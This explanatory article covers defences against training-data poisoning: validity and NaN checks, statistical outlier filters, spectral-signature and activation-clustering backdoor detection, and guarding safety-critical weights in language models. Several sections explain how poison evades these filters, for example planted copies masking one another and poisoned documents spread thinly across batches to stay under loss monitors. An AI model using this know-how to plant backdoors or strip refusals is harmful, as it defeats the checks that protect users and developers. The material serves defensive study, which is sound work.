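# Filtering anomalous training samples and limiting weight updates as defences against data poisoning and distribution shift

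## How training data can damage a model, and the reasoning behind the defences

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these weights to fit examples, which mostly come from sources the developer doesn't control, such as web pages, sensor readings, customers' messages and labels from paid annotators. Bad examples, whether supplied accidentally by a broken sensor or deliberately by an attacker, produce bad weights. Good examples can also go out of date when the world changes.

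*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks through training data, sorts the defences into six families, two of which are relevant here. Data sanitisation removes suspect examples before training. It requires access to the data and sometimes a trusted clean set for comparison. Robust training changes the training procedure so that malicious examples have less influence, which only someone who runs the training can do. The other four families inspect or repair a finished model, reconstruct an attacker's hidden signal, or screen inputs once the model is in use.

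### One training step

Training repeats one small operation many times. The program takes a batch of $m$ examples, each an input $x$ with its recorded answer $y$, and runs the model on them. A formula called the loss, $\ell$, turns each result into a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the recorded one. (For a language model the example is a passage of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.) The program then computes the gradient, written $\nabla_\theta\ell$: for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves all the weights $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction:

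$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. The change from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is the weight update.

A single bad example can change a model substantially, even though the formula averages over the batch. Take a model with one weight, $w$, that predicts $y$ as $wx$, with the squared error $(wx-y)^2$ as its loss. The true rule is $y = 2x$, the weight is already 2, and the batch holds $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, but someone has typed the last answer as 80 instead of 8. The three correct examples have zero gradient, since the model predicts them exactly. The faulty one has a gradient of $2 \times 4 \times (8 - 80) = -576$, which averages to $-144$ over the batch, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight jumps from 2 to 3.44. Each later batch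 without the typing error removes 15% of the remaining error in the weight, so it takes 17 of them to bring the weight back to within 0.1 of 2. Capping the size of the averaged gradient at 15 would have limited the jump to 0.15.

An example can also matter without producing a large gradient if no other examples counteract it. Give the same model a second weight, $v$, so that it predicts $wx + vt$, where $t$ is 1 when some odd marker appears in the input and 0 otherwise. The gradient for $v$ is $2t(wx + vt - y)$, which is zero on every example without the marker, no matter how many there are. Whoever supplies the few examples with the marker therefore controls $v$. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a language model. The toy model makes this result less surprising,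 although real networks share weights among many tasks and never separate them so completely.

### Ways for the data to go wrong

Faulty data contain unintended errors, such as the misplaced zero above or a non-finite value (a stored number that is infinite or "not a number" because a calculation had no defined result).

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoning is indiscriminate when the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker writes spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter that learns from it starts to block legitimate messages. Developers can usually notice this sort of attack by watching ordinary accuracy figures, which fall.

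Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour on chosen inputs or subjects and keeps the rest normal, so the usual performance figures look normal too. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a road-sign classifier reads nearly every sign correctly but mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign. Outside the laboratory, according to NIST, attackers caused VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, to misclassify a family of ransomware by submitting similar but not identical samples of it.

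A backdoor is targeted misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. The sign classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or even a writing style, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions for a successful attack. The poisoned training set must make the model respond to the trigger, and the model must perform about as well on inputs without the trigger as it would have if trained on clean data. Because of the second condition, a model with a backdoor can pass a routine test on clean data.

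The obvious way to poison a classifier is to give examples false labels, and the obvious remedy is to have people check the labels. Poisoning with correct labels (often "clean-label" poisoning) gets round the remedy. Suppose the attacker wants a certain stop sign, $z$, to pass for a speed limit. The attacker takes a real photograph of a speed-limit sign, $x$, correctly labelled, and searches for a change $\delta$ to its pixels, too slight for a person to notice, that makes

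$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z)\|^2$$

as small as possible. Here $\phi$ is the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. To a human checker the altered photograph is a speed-limit sign with the right label. To the network it sits almost on top of the stop sign, and training teaches the network to call that spot "speed limit". The trick depends on $\phi$ staying much the same during training, so it suits cases where a developer retrains only the last part of a ready-made network.

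Distribution shift is a change between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives, and it can happen without an attacker. *AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with partners in four countries. Its examples of distribution shift include a type of malware that is new to an anti-virus product and an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres, though an engineer could also call the second a fault.

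### Five things that look alike

The various terms for a strange example in the data depend on different kinds of fact, though people often use them interchangeably. The table illustrates these terms with records of house sales in a town where last year's prices averaged $300,000, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $60,000. A filter flags any price more than three standard deviations from that average. Each of the five examples in the right-hand column fits only its own row.

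| Term | What settles it | An example that is this and nothing else on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid example | It breaks a stated rule of form or range | An ordinary $300,000 sale with the date 31 February |
| Outlier | Its anomaly score, by a stated rule against a stated reference set, exceeds a threshold | An ordinary $300,000 sale that a clerk mistyped as $3,000,000 |
| Poisoned example | Somebody added or altered it in order to make the model misbehave | An invented sale at $270,000, planted to lower estimates for one street |
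| Rare valid example | It is correct and comes from a small part of the population the model should serve | A true sale of a houseboat at $250,000 |
| Example from changed conditions | The process that produces the data has changed since the reference data | A true sale of a standard house at $285,000 after interest rates rose |

Each property can occur alone, so none implies another. They can also occur together. A mansion that really sold for $2 million is both a rare valid example and an outlier, and an attacker who plants an absurd price produces a poisoned outlier. A program can check the stated rules and compute the score from the data it holds. The record alone doesn't establish who wrote it and why, whether it is true, or whether the market has changed, so a filter for poisoned records uses the score as a stand-in for those facts.

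Some papers define these categories differently. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) reserves "outlier" for examples from a shifted or entirely different distribution, which the original process could never have produced, and uses "atypical" for examples that the process produces only rarely. A filter has access only to a finite sample, not to the process itself, so a rare valid example with no neighbours in the sample can receive the same score as an outlier. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) separates atypical examples from noisy (mislabelled) ones, which can be just as hard for a model to learn. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns of methods that confuse these categories and filter out rare but valid samples as outliers.

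### The case for filtering

The argument for removing unusual examples as a defence against poison needs three premises.

1. Poison must differ from ordinary data to have an effect.
2. A detector can see the difference.
3. What the filter removes along with the poison is worth little.

Cinà and colleagues support the opening premise by arguing that poisoned examples would have no impact on training if they did not differ from the rest. This is at least partly right, because an example just like its neighbours pushes the weights where the neighbours were already pushing them. The survey then infers that poisoned examples typically behave as outliers, which is a further claim. The invented $270,000 sale differs from true prices on its street, and fifty like it would shift the model's estimates there, yet each has an unremarkable price. Poisoned examples must differ in a way that affects training,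 but the argument does not guarantee that the difference will be visible in a single example or in the quantity the filter scores.

Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that a general backdoor detector can exist. They argue that a trigger is simply a feature of the data, like a hat or a tennis ball in a photograph, and that natural data are full of features that only a few examples share and that sway a model's answer. Detecting a backdoor is then not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack. Existing defences rely on such assumptions, whether or not their designers state them. Some depend on poisoned and clean examples forming separate clusters inside the network, others on the trigger being small, and others on poisoned examples not helping accuracy on clean ones. Each assumption can hold for a particular attack, but an attacker who knows which one the defender relies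 on can try to make it false.

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) challenges the premise about cost. It models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as the many kinds of bird in the class "bird". Their frequencies have a long tail, meaning that a few are common and a great many are rare. A rare kind may have only one example in the training set. Each matters little alone, but together rare kinds can make up a sizeable share of what the model will later meet, and the model has only that one example from which to learn each of them. To come close to the best possible accuracy, it has to memorise those examples, including outliers. It will then also memorise some lone mislabelled examples, because it has nothing to check them against. A planted example can be memorised for the same reason.

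### The case for guarding particular weights

Developers train language models to behave safely, including by refusing harmful requests. Others then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, which may undo the refusals. One defence is to find the weights that matter most to safe behaviour and protect them. The developer can freeze these weights by setting their updates to zero, or can penalise changes only in certain directions. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) uses this distinction to classify the methods.

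1. Safe behaviour sits in weights that one can identify.
2. Harmful training must change those weights.
3. Useful training need not.

The search for safety-critical weights rests on an idea stated in *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), that weights do not contribute equally and some encode functions such as refusal. Some methods, such as the one in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), score every weight for its effect on safety and select the highest few per cent. Others select whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, or a run of consecutive layers. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) propose three criteria for judging the selected region. Interfering with it should change how the model answers safety-related questions (reliability) and leave other abilities alone (locality).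 The method should also find the same region when given different collections of harmful questions (convergent identifiability), because a region that changes with the questions probably reflects something about the questions themselves.

Even if a region met all of these tests, harmful training might still work without changing it. If switching off certain weights abolishes refusals, then refusals depend on those weights, but other changes might abolish refusals too. For example, training might change unguarded weights earlier in the network so that a harmful request no longer registers as harmful when it reaches the guarded ones.

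Whether a model can learn useful tasks without changing the guarded weights depends on how much safety and general ability rely on the same weights. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this overlap may be large, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so some weights probably serve both purposes. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing such weights inherently limits how well a model can adapt to new tasks.

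### Three rates

A filter's detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Reviewers often want to know what share of the removed examples were clean, which depends on both rates and on how rare the poison is. Suppose a million examples include 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It removes 900 poisoned examples and 9,990 clean ones, so about eleven in every twelve removed examples are clean, and 100 poisoned examples remain.

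The attack success rate measures whether those 100 do any harm to the trained model. It is the share of test prompts or inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor in a classifier, the tester adds the trigger to a set of inputs and counts how many get the attacker's label. Hershkovitz (2026) explains in *Data Poisoning Primer* that text is harder to score because an answer can go part of the way towards what the attacker wanted, so testers often grade it on a scale. A clean model will also produce the attacker's answer now and then by chance. An attack success rate of 12% is therefore alarming if the same model trained without poison scores zero, but it is not evidence of harm if that model also scores 12%.

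## Invalid values: examples and updates that are not finite numbers

Rejecting an example that contains a non-finite value requires no statistics and very little judgement, because a stored number is either finite or not. But the check is easy to get wrong, and a single missed value can make a model unusable.

### How one bad value spreads

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so every number format has a largest value. In the 16-bit format fp16 it is 65,504, and a larger result becomes infinity. The $300,000 house prices in the earlier table would all become infinite if a program stored the raw prices in fp16. Infinity plus one is infinity, but infinity minus infinity, infinity divided by infinity and infinity times zero have no defined answer. The computer records NaN for these, as it does for zero divided by zero.

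Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, describes training a small language model on the neural-network chip in Apple's computers. An earlier program for the chip always got a NaN loss at the second step, partly because intermediate values overflowed to infinity just before the softmax, the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so an infinite score leads to infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. Kumaresan capped the values at ±65,504, replaced any NaN in the gradients with zero, checked the weight files for non-finite values on loading and fixed an error in the order of loading. The model then trained for 1,000 steps without a NaN. Replacing NaN with zero lets training continue but hides whatever produced the NaN, so a developer who does this should at least count the replacements.

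The toy model $wx + vt$ from the previous section shows how the damage spreads. Suppose one record in the batch has NaN as its answer $y$. The gradient for $w$ is $2x(wx + vt - y)$, which is NaN. The gradient for $v$ is $2t(wx + vt - y)$, which is NaN even on a record without the marker, where $t$ is zero, because zero times NaN is NaN. The batch averages are also NaN, because NaN plus anything is NaN, so one update makes both weights NaN. Every later prediction, loss and gradient is then NaN too. No number of correct batches will undo this, whereas 17 were enough to undo the mistyped 80, so the developer has to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The same thing happens in a large network, because the gradient for each weight contains the derivative of the loss as a factor.

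### A threshold test that NaN passes

Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, checking whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to any number always gives false. This affects the filter that flags a house price more than three standard deviations from the average, because a NaN price has a NaN score. The rule "reject if the score exceeds 3" accepts that price, while the rule "accept only if the score is at most 3" rejects it, although the two rules agree on every ordinary number.

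Rewriting the rule is not enough if the program computes the average from the same data it is filtering. One NaN among a thousand prices turns the average into NaN, then the standard deviation, then all thousand scores. The first rule then accepts every price, including the sale that a clerk mistyped as $3,000,000, and the second rejects every price. An infinite price has the same effect, because computing the standard deviation means subtracting an infinite average from an infinite price, which gives NaN.

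The checks therefore have to run in a particular order:

1. Type and schema: does each field exist, and does it hold the kind of value it should?
2. Finiteness: is each number finite?
3. Range: is each number possible for its field?
4. Statistics: is the example unusual compared with a reference set?

The type check comes before the finiteness check because a program must convert text to a number before it can test whether the value is finite, and in some programming languages the text "nan" converts to an actual NaN. The range check catches values that are finite but absurd, such as a price of −1 that another program wrote to signal an error. A program also needs to repeat the finiteness check whenever it moves data into a smaller format, because a value such as 300,000 is finite in 32 bits but becomes infinite in fp16.

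A schema is a written statement of what each field may contain: its type, whether it may be absent, how many values it may hold and which values are allowed. Many programs store a blank field as NaN, so a blanket rule against NaN can discard valid examples. The houseboat from the earlier table has no garden, so its garden area is blank, and the rule would throw out a valid sale. If the schema marks this field as optional, the program can fill it with an agreed substitute before testing for finiteness.

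The historical model for this kind of checking is the system that Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) described in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. It was part of Google's machine-learning platform, and hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. Zinkevich and colleagues report that it caught errors early, improved models and saved engineers' time. One difficulty they discuss is that machine-learning programs keep running when the data take an unexpected form. Ordinary software often crashes when a field holds the wrong thing, which alerts someone to the problem, but a model that receives −1 in place of a price just returns a somewhat worse estimate.

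### When clipping meets an infinite gradient

Clean data can still produce an invalid update, so developers also check the loss and the gradient. Many deal with extreme gradients by clipping, which multiplies any gradient $g$ longer than a limit $\tau$ by $\tau/\|g\|$ to reduce its length to $\tau$. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if the length is infinite, the factor $\tau/\infty$ is zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the training program ignores the batch without reporting an error.

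A gradient's computed length can be infinite even when all its entries are finite. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the largest number in the usual 32-bit format is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If an entry is $2 \times 10^{19}$, its square is too large to store. The gradient $(3, 4, 2\times10^{19})$ therefore has infinite computed length, and clipping multiplies it by zero, giving $(0, 0, 0)$. If the third entry were infinite, clipping would multiply infinity by zero and produce a NaN. If it were NaN, the length would also be NaN, and clipping would turn the other two entries into NaN.

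The weights still move when the gradient is zero, because common optimisers (the programs that turn gradients into updates) keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and continue to move the weights in that direction. When many machines average their gradients, an overflow on one machine can cause the work of all of them to be lost for that step, though Altenbernd and colleagues tested only a single processor.

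In their experiments, training without clipping did worse and stopped making progress altogether. The optimiser AdamW divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. One enormous gradient can make that average permanently infinite, so every later update to the weight is zero. Clipping is therefore worth using, but a program has to check that the gradient's length is finite before it clips.

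### Hardware that miscalculates silently

Altenbernd and colleagues studied silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns wrong results without any error message. They flipped individual bits during the matrix multiplications of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the bits that set a number's order of magnitude did measurable damage. Nearly all the harm came from faults in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients.

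Their detector follows $R_t$, the typical size (root mean square) of the weight update at step $t$ in whichever group of weights moved most. It flags a step when

$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during the first part of training, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient's length since the previous step, and $\alpha$ is a sensitivity setting. A jump in the gradient's length therefore lowers the threshold for an alarm. NaN would not trigger this comparison either, so the detector separately tests whether the gradient's length is finite. After an alarm, the program computes the step again.

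With a fault about every 100 steps, the 60-million-parameter model ended at a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.50 for a healthy run. Recomputing the flagged steps brought the loss back to 3.50, and the larger models recovered as fully. The detector slowed training by about 1%. These faults were far more frequent than real ones. The experimenters also switched them off during recomputation, so recovery might be worse on a machine where the same faults recur.

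Real faulty machines are harder to detect. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the same training on a healthy machine and on each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The errors in the gradient were small, at most 5.1% of the true gradient's length. During pre-training (the long first stage, on general text), the faulty machines' loss curves were practically identical to the healthy machine's, but their models' weights drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. One machine, Node 10, miscalculated throughout, but the errors were not visible in its loss during either pre-training or fine-tuning.

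Most of this corruption did little harm. Models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines scored about as well as the model from the healthy machine, and disagreed with it no more often than a model trained on the same data in a different order did. On Node 6, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model scored zero, against 91% for the model from the healthy machine. On two other nodes, the loss jumped similarly midway through fine-tuning but recovered.

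Such faults occur regularly in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. A finiteness test would have missed errors like Node 10's, because a wrong number is usually still finite. Checksums on the matrix multiplications didn't detect the faults reliably either. Ma and colleagues suggest repeating part of each step on a spare machine and comparing the gradients, which would also catch errors that a machine makes repeatedly.

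### Loss spikes and the habit of skipping batches

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, measures spikes against the median of recent losses, which a brief spike hardly changes. Its successor, *K2-Horizon* (2026), counts a spike as starting when the loss exceeds that median by more than five times the median absolute deviation, which is the loss's usual distance from the median.

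Training teams have long suspected the batch being processed when a spike occurs. When Google trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model, the developers saw about 20 spikes. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that each time they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had set off the spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from Ant Group's Ling team, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test results down to the level of guessing. The team's program skips the affected update and puts its data back at random into later batches. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate. Retrying the data saves good examples that happened to coincide with a spike, but it would also give a poisoned example another chance to affect the model.

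The K2-Horizon team used a monitor that automatically restarts the run from a checkpoint if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once. Over the 450,000 pre-training steps of their largest model, the team made 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps each. Fixed thresholds like these suit only one range of losses. When the team changed the mix of training data partway through, the average loss initially rose from 0.88 to 1.10 although nothing was wrong. A monitor coded exactly this way also needs a separate check that the loss is finite, because the comparison NaN > 0.97 is false.

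There is some evidence that particular data cause spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in the training of the model Mellum 2 to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token (a word or piece of a word) repeated from beginning to end. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports many long repetitions in the batches where the predecessor of the open model OLMo 2 had spiked during training. The OLMo 2 team removed every document in which a run of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times. Their training program also detects such repetitions as it loads data and excludes them from the loss. Gradient spikes became much less common but did not disappear.

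That rule causes a small loss of data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that planted documents in OLMo 2's training data to see what the model would retain. The filter masked 43 pieces of 18 planted documents. Two documents appeared only once, and the filter masked the only piece of each, so the model learned nothing from them.

The OLMo 2 team are cautious about blaming repetition for spikes, because the same repetition could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or stop causing one after they reshuffled the data. Likewise, when PaLM's developers replayed the suspect batches from different checkpoints, the spikes didn't return. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose developers could not trace its spikes to any particular data, and prevented them by changing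 the model's architecture and an optimiser setting.

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimiser to its earlier state. This only delayed the spikes. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the spikes, but the model learned less well.

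The worst token Chen and colleagues found was in an ordinary sentence about a war commemoration, where the model had to complete the word "Commandery". It gave the right ending so little probability that the loss on that token was 610. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. The fault was in the model, which had reached a state where an ordinary word could produce an absurd prediction. A small change to its normalisation layers, which keep internal values at a steady scale, suppressed these loss spikes in all five pairs of runs they compared.

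Chen and colleagues provoked their spikes by training small models at unusually high learning rates, and they acknowledge that spikes in large production runs may behave differently. PaLM's developers got through training by skipping batches, but the replay result suggests that this worked because it changed the pairing of data and model state, not because the skipped data were bad. A spike is therefore a reason to inspect the batch, the hardware and the optimiser, but weak grounds for discarding the batch permanently. Some spikes need no response. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a biology model whose developers left its spikes alone and found no meaningful loss of quality on held-out data afterwards.

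### Why poisoned examples pass

The finiteness test removes every non-finite value in the data it examines. Once the schema has handled blank fields, it has no false positives, because real house prices are always finite. The test also gives some protection against sabotage, since an attacker could otherwise submit a single NaN to stop a training run or disable a badly ordered outlier filter.

Invalid values are no use to an attacker who wants to change what the model does, because a model full of NaN produces no usable output. The invented $270,000 house sale would pass validity checks, since it has the right type, is finite and falls well within the possible range. A schema describes the form of a record, and anyone who can submit records can usually learn that form and write false records that match it.

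Monitoring the loss doesn't help much either, because one example is a small part of a batch. Each batch for the largest K2-Horizon model held 4,096 sequences, and the average loss late in pre-training was about 0.98. If one poisoned sequence were so strange that the model could do no better than guess evenly among the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary, the loss on that sequence would be $\ln 250{,}624 \approx 12.4$. This would raise the batch average by $(12.4 - 0.98)/4096$, or about 0.003, but the monitor restarts the run only if the average rises by 0.22. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack. If an attacker spread 250 such strange documents over 250 batches, the loss curve would look normal.

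## Statistical outliers: how a filter scores examples and sets its threshold

An example can pass the checks on type, finiteness and range and still be unusual. A statistical filter for unusual examples has a reference set, a score and a threshold, each of which must be chosen. The reference set is the data that define what is normal. The score is a formula that gives stranger examples higher numbers. The threshold is the highest score the filter accepts. In the rule for house prices, the reference set is last year's sales, the score is the distance from the average price in standard deviations, and the threshold is 3. Changing any of these changes which examples count as outliers. For example, an ordinary $300,000 house would be an outlier if last year's sales had all been mansions.

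Developers often have no trusted data, so they usually compare each example with the same dataset they want to clean. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the general procedure. The defender computes summary quantities $\beta$ from the whole dataset, including any poison, then gives each example $x$ with label $y$ a score $s_\beta(x, y)$. The defender discards the examples that score too high for their class and trains on the rest. A separate trusted reference set would keep the poison out of $\beta$, but it costs money to collect and goes out of date.

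### Five classic scores

Koh and colleagues use five scores, all for classifiers that sort examples into two classes. Let $\mu_y$ be the centroid of class $y$, meaning the average of its examples. The simplest score is the distance to that centroid:

$$s = \|x - \mu_y\|$$

Scoring an example by its Euclidean distance from its class centroid treats all features equally, which can be a weakness. Suppose class A has its centroid at (0, 0) and class B at (10, 0). Two examples labelled A, at (0, 6) and (6, 0), both score 6, although the one at (6, 0) is closer to B's centroid than to A's.

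The slab score counts only movement along the line between the two centroids:

$$s = \left|(\mu_A - \mu_B)^\top (x - \mu_y)\right|$$

The example at (0, 6) now scores 0 and the one at (6, 0) scores 60. The idea is that a classifier separates the classes roughly along this line, so an example displaced along it can move the border most. Displacement in any other direction doesn't affect the score, so even an example at (0, 600) scores 0.

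The third score is the training loss, $s = \ell(\hat\theta; x, y)$, where $\hat\theta$ is a model trained on the full, unfiltered dataset. For a linear classifier this resembles the slab score, except that training determines the direction. It is good at finding wrong labels, because a model trained on thousands of correct labels fits a few random wrong ones badly. But $\hat\theta$ is also trained on the poison, and if it fits the poisoned examples well, their loss is low.

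The subspace score assumes that clean data vary in only a few directions:

$$s = \|(I - \beta\beta^\top)\,x\|$$

The columns of $\beta$ are the $k$ directions that capture most of the variation, and the formula measures how much of $x$ remains after removing its component along them. Suppose houses have about one room for every 20 square metres. If area is measured in units of 20 square metres, they all lie near the line where area equals rooms. A house at (5, 5) scores 0, and so does a palace at (50, 50), because it has the usual ratio of area to rooms. A house at (5, 1), with 100 square metres in a single room, scores 2.8. Koh and colleagues choose the smallest $k$ that leaves about 5% of the data's total squared size unexplained.

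The last score is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 5$ in the experiments. It doesn't depend on the data having a particular overall shape, which is useful when a class forms several clumps and its centroid lies in the empty space between them. However, if an attacker plants six identical examples, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six score 0 wherever they are.

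### How planted values hide one another

The six copies are a case of masking, in which outliers make one another look normal. Masking also affects the most familiar score, the number of standard deviations from the mean. Eight sensor readings of 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 13 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so a reading of 30 would score 10.7. If an attacker adds two readings of 30 and the filter computes its statistics from all ten values, the mean rises to 14 and the standard deviation to 8.2. Each 30 then scores only 1.96, so a filter with a threshold of 3 keeps both.

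Making the planted values more extreme would not expose them. If a share $p$ of the data sits at one distant point, its score can never exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

because the planted values also inflate the standard deviation that the filter divides by. With two values in ten the limit is 2, even if the attacker plants two readings of a billion. A threshold of 3 therefore cannot catch any such group that makes up a tenth or more of the data.

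The median and the median absolute deviation resist this because they depend mainly on the order of the values, not on the size of the extremes. The median of the ten readings is 10.5, and the median distance from it is 2. The filter multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to get a spread of 2.97. The constant makes the spread match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The value 30 now scores $(30 - 10.5)/2.97 = 6.6$, so the filter catches both planted readings. An attacker needs to supply about half the data to move these statistics at will. However, if more than half the values are identical, the spread is zero. The identical values then score zero divided by zero, which is NaN, and all the others score infinity. A program should therefore set a minimum spread.

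Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as sensor noise, whereas an attacker can place all the poisoned examples together and choose their positions to evade the detector.

### Scores from inside a neural network

A backdoor trigger may be a single pixel, which hardly changes an image's distance from other images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that the signal in raw images was too weak for their detector. Training amplifies the signal because the trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so a network tends to learn a strong response to it. This response moves the poisoned images away from the clean ones in the network's internal representation. The defender therefore trains a network on the untrusted data, records the representation $h_i$ of each example at a late layer, uses these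 representations to filter the examples, and retrains from scratch on what remains.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network can give the same label based on different features. It identifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it labels a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit because it detects both a stop sign and a sticker. For each class, the method takes the representations at the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions, and splits them into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving.

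Since k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, the defender needs another test to decide whether either group is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three:

- Relative size. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, so a group smaller than the largest share that an attacker could plausibly have planted is suspect.
- Silhouette score. This measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the other. If it exceeds about 0.10 to 0.15, two groups describe the class well, and the smaller one is suspect.
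- Reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the group and uses it to classify the group's members. If more of them get some other single label than get their own, the group is suspect. A network that has never seen the stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits will mostly call them stop signs.

A rare but valid group could fail all three tests. For example, electronic speed-limit signs might form a small, distinct group, and a network trained without them might well misread them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues therefore also suggest showing a person a mosaic or an average of the images in each group, which would let the person quickly see that these signs are valid.

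Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, needs no groups. It finds the direction $v$ in which the representations of a class spread out most (the top singular vector of the centred data) and scores each example by its squared distance from the class average $\bar h$ along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left((h_i - \bar h)^\top v\right)^2$$

Scoring examples along $v$, the direction of greatest spread, works if the poison creates that direction. If the mean of a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is a distance $\Delta$ from the mean of the rest, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two means. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added images of planes carrying a trigger to the bird class. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next largest rose only from 1,116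 to 1,207.

They also prove a condition under which the method must work. If neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some threshold on $\tau$ catches all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poison and removes less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples. With 5% poison, the groups must be about 11σ apart, and with 1% about 24σ. Smaller attacks therefore have to stand out more before the guarantee applies. Even when it does apply, the filter may remove about as many clean examples as poisoned ones, since clean examples are so much more numerous.

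Later work changed the score. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough for models of program code, and combined the projections onto the top ten. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) omits the square and flags scores well above the mean. Without the square, the filter can miss poisoned examples, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid directions of greatest spread and the poisoned examples may receive large negative scores instead of large positive ones.

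A more serious difficulty is that clean data may vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned, with the same spread but a mean 6 units away in the narrow direction. The gap adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 36 = 1.7$ to the variance in the narrow direction, bringing it to 2.7. The variance in the wide direction is still 100, so the method scores examples along that direction, where the poisoned ones don't stand out.

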